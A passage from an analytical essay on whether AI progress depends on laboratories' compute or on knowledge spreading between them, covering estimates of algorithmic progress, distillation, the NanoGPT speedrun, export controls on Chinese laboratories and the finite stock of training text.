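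The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The post estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level with less compute than any earlier model. In the comments on LessWrong, its author agreed that leaving out closed models without good compute estimates was a weakness, but expected the omission to make the figure too low.

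| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark ability, most capable models | About 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark ability, models with the best methods | About 9× (3× to 40×) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an existing ability, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

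These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers only pre-training, and post-training has improved a great deal since 2023. Catching up is also easier than going first, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can read what others have published and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained on another model's outputs, because the training compute of such a model doesn't include everything that went into making it.

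Most other estimates are near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists one of about threefold and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* for an estimate of about tenfold across all stages of development.

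If methods improve threefold a year, Laboratory B needs a lead in methods of roughly two years to make up for having a tenth of the compute. If they improve sixtyfold a year, it needs less than seven months. At the faster rate, B could soon match what A has already done, but it might still be unable to overtake A.

Some of the progress these studies credit to better methods may come from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from large AI laboratories. If he is right, people outside the laboratories contributed much of the progress that looks like clever engineering.

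Whatever the exact rate, compute seems to have mattered more than methods over the decade up to 2023. Ho and colleagues concluded this in 2024, estimating that methods contributed a little over four orders of magnitude and compute about seven.

### GPT-5 and its larger predecessor

A more recent comparison involves only two models. Epoch AI says that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the combined benchmark scale at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The difference is about equal to a year of progress at the frontier.

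With the average k of 0.168 from the Llama results, OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4.5 with about 28 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale alone. The estimate ranges from 16 to 106 times across the three Llama families. Better methods evidently replaced a lot of training compute here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability depends on the size of the training run.

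But GPT-5 reasons at length before answering, so it also uses more compute per question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made the models much more expensive to run. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model older than GPT-4.5, had already scored 2.28. So the new method partly saved compute and partly moved it from training to use. The comparison also leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on experiments on how to train GPT-5.

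### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas produced the roughly 22,000-fold saving in compute that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced it only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap.

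They then included estimates from other research. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, contributed a gain of about 2-fold, better data about 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Suppose the reducible error of an old design is proportional to C^(−p), where C is training compute, and that of a new design falls faster, as C^(−q). The new design then needs less compute to match an old-design run of size C, by a factor proportional to C^(1 − p/q). If p were 0.08 and q were 0.10, for example, this factor would grow as C^0.2, so it would be ten times larger for a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers who tested the new design only on small networks would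 badly underestimate how much compute it saves in large runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and text | 3.7× |
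| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits savings that multiply. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, all the changes together might reduce the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A developer with few chips would therefore have gained more from waiting for better hardware than from a decade of published research.

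Measured rates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing anything else. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's methods seem to improve by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They don't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because they save the same factor of two in compute at every scale. A forecaster may therefore mistake growth in compute for steady algorithmic progress.

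The extrapolation from small test networks covers several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than the experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, and the two largest changes still accounted for most of the saving. They didn't test different datasets themselves, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

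Genewein and colleagues instead attribute algorithmic progress largely to many incremental changes. This disagreement affects how much the exchange of knowledge matters. If progress consists of hundreds of small refinements, a laboratory that reads everyone's papers has a big advantage over one that doesn't. If it depends mainly on two changes in a decade, a laboratory needs to learn only those two, and how much it gains from them then depends on its chips.

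The pattern may also result from how researchers chose their problems. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer gets more compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for, and might find, methods that work well with a fixed amount of compute.

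Small developers may not be permanently behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a model of the industry in which AI systems trained on small budgets eventually catch up with the frontier, and concludes that scale-dependent methods wouldn't change this. However, this result requires that at least some improvements in methods reach everyone.

### What it costs to find a new method

A method that helps only in large training runs may still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

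The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could do that in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they produced the same result more efficiently and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these needed many chips at once, but only briefly. Barnett concluded that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations even if nobody had been allowed more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s.

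Together with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, this suggests that the transformer was cheap to invent and that its largest benefits went to whoever could afford to train big models. So at least some of the most important ideas don't take a lot of money to come up with, although making full use of them might.

But new methods are taking more compute to develop. Excluding those that took almost no calculation, the compute used per method grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of compute fell. If this continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett also counted only published experiments and left out failed attempts, later tests at a larger scale, post-training methods and anything that closed laboratories kept to themselves. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully, so these figures aren't the minimum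 each discovery required.

However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Experiments here include any training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product. Cunningham and colleagues mention similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

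The compute used for these experiments can be counted as a resource or as a cost of producing knowledge. The company's accountants treat it as a resource, and someone who believes in a resource threshold can fairly point out that money bought the ideas. But experiments produce knowledge, and another laboratory may be able to use the result without repeating the experiment.

Suppose laboratory A has 100 units of compute and, like OpenAI, uses 90 for experiments and 10 for its final training run. Laboratory B has only 10 units. If B learns everything that A's experiments revealed, it can use all 10 for its own final run, which will then be as large as A's. Free access to A's results saves B the 90 units of compute it would have needed to run the same experiments.

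In practice B would have to repeat some experiments to make the methods work on its own chips and data, so it would be somewhat behind. It would also depend on A continuing to experiment. If each laboratory waited for the other's results, neither would learn anything new. The laboratory that makes a discovery therefore needs compute for experiments, and the others need less of it the more easily the discovery spreads.

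### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A laboratory that can't copy someone else's results might still save compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well this works from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise their costs, the formula for research output implies that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

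where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of compute. The elasticity is therefore the slope that relates compute per researcher to relative prices. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and got a slope of 2.58. Compute and researchers would then be good substitutes.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one. It replaces compute with the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers don't help without more large experiments.

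The two versions give different results because they imply opposite price trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies devoted a larger share of their budgets to it, which is what we'd expect if compute could replace researchers. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest model uses ten times as much compute, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Since companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

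These data make it hard to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not change the slope. But the assumption also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimate of 90% gives a very different ratio, partly because it counts far more training as experimental.

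The first estimate isn't robust either. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 rather than above it. At an elasticity of 0.89, compute wouldn't be much of a bottleneck for a long time. With equal weights and fixed compute, extra research effort could raise output at most about 325-fold, compared with twofold at an elasticity of 0.5.

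Barnett's data suggest that the truth lies between the two versions. The compute behind published innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, so experiments did get larger, contrary to the first version. The second version assumes that experiments keep pace with the leading models, but the training compute of those models grew four- to fivefold a year. This evidence is only indirect, since published papers leave out so much of what the companies do.

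Better ideas could also come to replace compute by making small experiments more informative. If researchers can predict how a method will perform in a frontier run from a test a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe make such predictions harder, but theories that explain when a method's advantage will grow could make them easier.

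### When AI systems do the research

The elasticity becomes far more important if AI systems can do the work of researchers. Better methods would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they could find still better methods. Whitfill and Wu describe progress as

improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current quality of the methods, F is the research output from the earlier formula, and θ is a constant. φ says whether earlier improvements make the next one easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With fixed compute and AI that can fully replace human researchers, progress becomes explosive under these conditions:

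| Elasticity | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the first condition, φ > 1, fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. The last condition is much easier to meet, so the likelihood of an explosion depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

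Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's estimates inconclusive and instead study the whole feedback loop between AI ability and AI research. They ask whether AI progress could speed up by itself without any growth in compute or human labour. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of the methods adds about 4.5 points. Research inputs and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

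Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase in productivity at no more than about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. A fourfold increase over 16 points comes to about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. At 9% per point, a gain of 4.5 points raises research effort about 1.5-fold, which speeds up progress but isn't enough to keep it accelerating.

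The loop could still become strong enough soon, because the benefit per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. But when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements at first, then mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

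AI might also accelerate only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any resources, the total would only halve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. Its model deliberately omits bottlenecks in compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a laboratory with enough AI researchers would run out of compute to test their ideas.

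If AI systems eventually did all the research, compute would supply both the research effort and the experiments. A laboratory with ten times as many chips could then run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments, so its research output would be ten times as large at any elasticity. Laboratory B couldn't make up for its shortage of chips with more research effort, because that effort would also require chips, though it could still gain a great deal from results that A had already produced.

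## How knowledge passes between laboratories and what secrecy does to it

How much one laboratory gains from another's discoveries depends on how it obtains them. Economists speak of a spillover when others use knowledge that an organisation produced without paying its full cost. In AI, knowledge spills over through papers, through people who change jobs, and through model weights and code that anyone can download. Competitors can also learn from a product by watching what it does or by training their own models on its output.

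### Papers, people and published weights

A paper can spread a method around the world in a day. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other groups could build one from the description. But researchers mostly publish what worked, so a laboratory that reads about a success may still have to repeat many failures that nobody wrote up. Laboratories can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute and data out of its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety.

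People who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and which settings are delicate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* lists experiment design, research taste and running enormous computing clusters among the skills of AI research, and argues that too much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads.

This kind of knowledge moves with the people who have it, and money affects where they go. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether laboratories with little compute can compete, puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for prices. Some people leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move from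 universities to the richest laboratories, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Laboratory A can therefore use its money to hire B's people as well as to buy chips.

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives others its abilities at once, without their having to pay for the training run. They can run the model, adapt it and study how it works, though the weights don't include the training data or the failed experiments. Only a few companies publish weights for models near the frontier. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people talked about had almost always been Meta's, but that over the previous year they had all come from China. According to Epoch AI, Meta had been backing away from openness, while the success of DeepSeek's R1 led Baidu to start publishing weights. A change of policy at a handful of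 companies could therefore end much of this sharing, although people could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, but it withheld the details of the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed in February 2025. By August, 11 months after o1-preview, OpenAI itself had published the weights of a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b. By comparison, open models took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4.

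R1 may also have taken much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much.

OpenAI's competitors benefited partly from learning that its method worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since a laboratory that knows something is possible will put more effort into it. Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. This kind of spillover is very hard to prevent, because selling a product reveals that the method works even if the company keeps the details secret.

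The four months between o1-preview and R1 probably make the spillover look faster than it was. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, in February 2024, well before o1-preview came out. It was already working on the problem and might have reached a similar result without OpenAI, though perhaps later.

### Training on a competitor's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A laboratory sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models as the students. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

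| Model | Weights active for each token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students kept most of the teacher's ability, while the smallest lost more than half of it. This kind of distillation can be done with about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, a tiny amount compared with the text developers use for pre-training.

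Distillation without permission is harder to study. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Google has complained that one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that would be a billion tokens, a quarter of what it takes to distil R1. These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders can't easily check how many answers were used in training or how much they helped.

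On a single mathematics benchmark, distillation can save several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own trial and error. A developer can also block distillation by offering its best model only to selected customers.

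With distillation, a second laboratory doesn't have to pay again for the teacher model's huge training run. A believer in resource thresholds could reasonably object that the knowledge still isn't free, because someone had to pay for that run.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, which is about what the smallest version of GPT-2 achieves. According to Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training text, and they must repeat their runs often enough to show that they didn't reach the target by luck. They publish their code, so the next contestant can start from the current record. The hardware stays the same, so it can't explain any of the improvement.

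| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and encoding of word positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several refinements to the network's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes, down from 7.2 | FlexAttention, a new software library |
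| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many small changes |

According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors had set 77 records and made training 31 times faster by March 2026. In June, Wang (2026) reported a claimed record of 77.34 seconds.

METR sorted the records by where their main ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas that contestants adapted from elsewhere contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale about 86% of the improvement came from ideas that originated outside the contest. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, perhaps because contestants first used up what other people already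 knew. METR used an AI model to help with the sorting, which involved a lot of judgement.

The one early invention, Muon, also depended on exchange. An optimizer is the rule that converts a network's errors into changes to its weights. The proposed changes to one layer form a matrix G, which we can write as

G = U S Vᵀ

where S contains the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, which makes the changes about equally strong in every direction. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications. By Jordan's estimate it learns as much from about two thirds of the text, and adds less than 2% to the running time. He had worked out several of the details in an earlier contest on image recognition. The idea of approximating U Vᵀ by multiplication came from a draft paper that another researcher, Jeremy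 Bernstein, had sent him.

*Aster* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which it had trained with Muon, nine months after Muon's first speedrun record. Z.ai also used Muon to train GLM-4.5. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 250,000 times as much as the speedrun in which Muon first appeared. So at least one idea from a public contest also worked at a much larger scale.

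Most of the other tricks probably won't do as well. When Jordan applied the October 2024 version of the code to a model with 1.5 billion weights, the cost of training fell from $576 to $233, a factor of 2.5. The same version had made the small model train roughly 3.5 times faster, so much of the gain carried over, but not all. He expects some of the tricks to fail in larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the speedrun as a useful small-scale picture of algorithmic progress, but warns that it misses effects that depend on scale.

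The 31-fold speedup also overstates how much the contestants reduced the calculation needed, because part of the speedup came from using the chips more fully. METR cites two analyses that found the FLOP needed to train a model of this kind had fallen only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019.

Shared code passes on more knowledge than papers do. Many of the improvements made in the NanoGPT speedrun contest in the second half of 2025 existed only in the contest's own code, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), shows how much contestants gain from reading each other's work. Two AI agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record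 from 2,990 steps to 2,930, mainly by combining and tuning published ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

### How far followers trail

If knowledge spread instantly and compute didn't matter, followers would be level with the leaders. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and identified the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. To allow for errors in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

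That standard is generous, and the lag was six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. The followers may also do unusually well on public tests, because developers can tune their models for those tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

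The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, the best open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025.

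AISI warned that followers might not match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026, and later results suggest it was right to be cautious. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But it was far behind them when the British and American institutes tested it on finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if the American models refuse many questions about cyberattacks, because a model trained on their answers would have fewer examples to learn from.

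All of these lags describe past progress, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A developer whose open model matches the frontier of four months ago won't necessarily match today's frontier four months from now. Whether it does depends on what it learns and how much compute it has by then.

### Progress since laboratories became more secretive

GPT-4's uninformative report came at the start of a more secretive period. It's hard to measure how much knowledge laboratories have withheld, because nobody can count unwritten papers, but Epoch AI's estimates of training compute offer an indirect sign. For models released in November and December 2025, its table gives estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, which have open weights, but lists training compute as unknown for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are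 closed.

The scores of OpenAI's models show no sign that secrecy has slowed progress. GPT-4 scored 126 on the Capabilities Index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by nearly 12 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If progress depends mainly on the open exchange of knowledge, we might expect secrecy to have slowed it.

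Someone who thinks resources drive progress can easily explain this by pointing out that compute kept growing, so it didn't matter much that laboratories stopped telling each other everything. A supporter of the knowledge-exchange account would reply that knowledge kept spreading anyway. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 delayed its competitors by months at most, and hundreds of researchers still share results inside each large company. Progress might also have been faster with full publication, but we can't observe that.

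The leaders could also still read what everyone else published, including DeepSeek's papers on more efficient ways to run and train models. Secrecy by a few laboratories therefore mostly hurts the followers. If every laboratory became secretive, the leaders would suffer too, because they would have much less to read. The record since 2023 is good evidence that a few leading laboratories can become secretive without slowing down, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if the whole field did.

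### Chinese laboratories under export controls

In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories could still read papers, download open models and use many American products. The controls therefore came close to an experiment that limits access to compute while knowledge continues to spread.

Epoch AI's estimates show how much some developers achieved with relatively little training compute:

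| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If methods improved only threefold a year, making up that difference in compute would take more than two years. Moonshot may have gained the rest from distillation, faster progress in post-training or tuning to public benchmarks, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute could also be wrong. Kimi K2.5 also scored about the same as Grok 4, which may have taken 86 times as much compute.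 This counts against the view that ability depends on the size of the training run, though Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok models were probably inefficient for their size.

The controls were an imperfect experiment in limiting compute. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, so outsiders don't know exactly how many they use. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. If Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is right, each chip ran at about a third of its top speed, which is realistic. But these figures cover only the final run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, which would have allowed far more experiments than 2,048 chips could support.

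High scores also don't guarantee that a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

All this fits the knowledge-exchange account, in which a laboratory with a tenth of the compute can stay within months of the leaders if it can learn from them. But defenders of the resource-threshold account can point to who those leaders are. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the Capabilities Index from 2023 to early 2026 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

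These readings are compatible if compute determines who leads and the exchange of knowledge determines how far behind the others are. Epoch AI mostly favors compute. It points out that even a laboratory that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leaders moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, still used much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. Learning from others evidently saved them only part of the experimental work.

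The gap could also grow, and Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said it may already be widening. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips. If these companies also stopped selling access to their best models, Chinese laboratories would lose much of what they can learn through distillation while falling further behind in compute.

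## Training data as a finite stock and as continuing participation

A laboratory that loses access to its competitors' models can still train on what everyone else has written. In the resource-threshold account, this text is a quantity, like compute, and developers count it in tokens. In the knowledge-exchange account, most of it is what people wrote to one another, so new text appears only as long as they keep writing.

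Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, shows how much it matters whether training data is treated as a finite stock or as continuing participation. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site held about 60 million questions and answers by January 2026. Even at 500 tokens each, that is only 30 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the text on the searchable web, so losing the site would barely change the total stock. Yet the last leading models with published training data included text from Stack Overflow and its sister sites as a core component, and OpenAI signed a partnership with the company in 2024.

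### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when developers would run out of public text. In the updated version of their estimate, Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. The average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

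Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted for quality, because only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, and for training on the same text several times, which they treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. This leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

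The largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach about 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute, and concluded that developers would probably use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would use it up about a year earlier.

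This forecast is hard to check because the leading laboratories no longer publish the size of their training sets. But a developer following the Chinchilla rule would need about 41 trillion tokens for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4. That is a tenth of the effective stock. The early end of the forecast therefore looks too early, but 2028 is still plausible if training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year. They may grow more slowly, because developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, which requires far less human text.

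The corrected Chinchilla formula also shows the effect of running out of text. With 400 trillion tokens and a model of 20 trillion weights, the reducible error is about 0.021, of which 0.0095 comes from the limited text. More chips would allow a bigger model, but even an infinitely large one would remove only the other 0.0114, so data would then be the limiting input. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

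Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get around the shortage with more efficient training, data from other fields and model-generated text. Private messages and closed social networks might hold enough text to delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but using it would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce only about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

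### The decline of Stack Overflow

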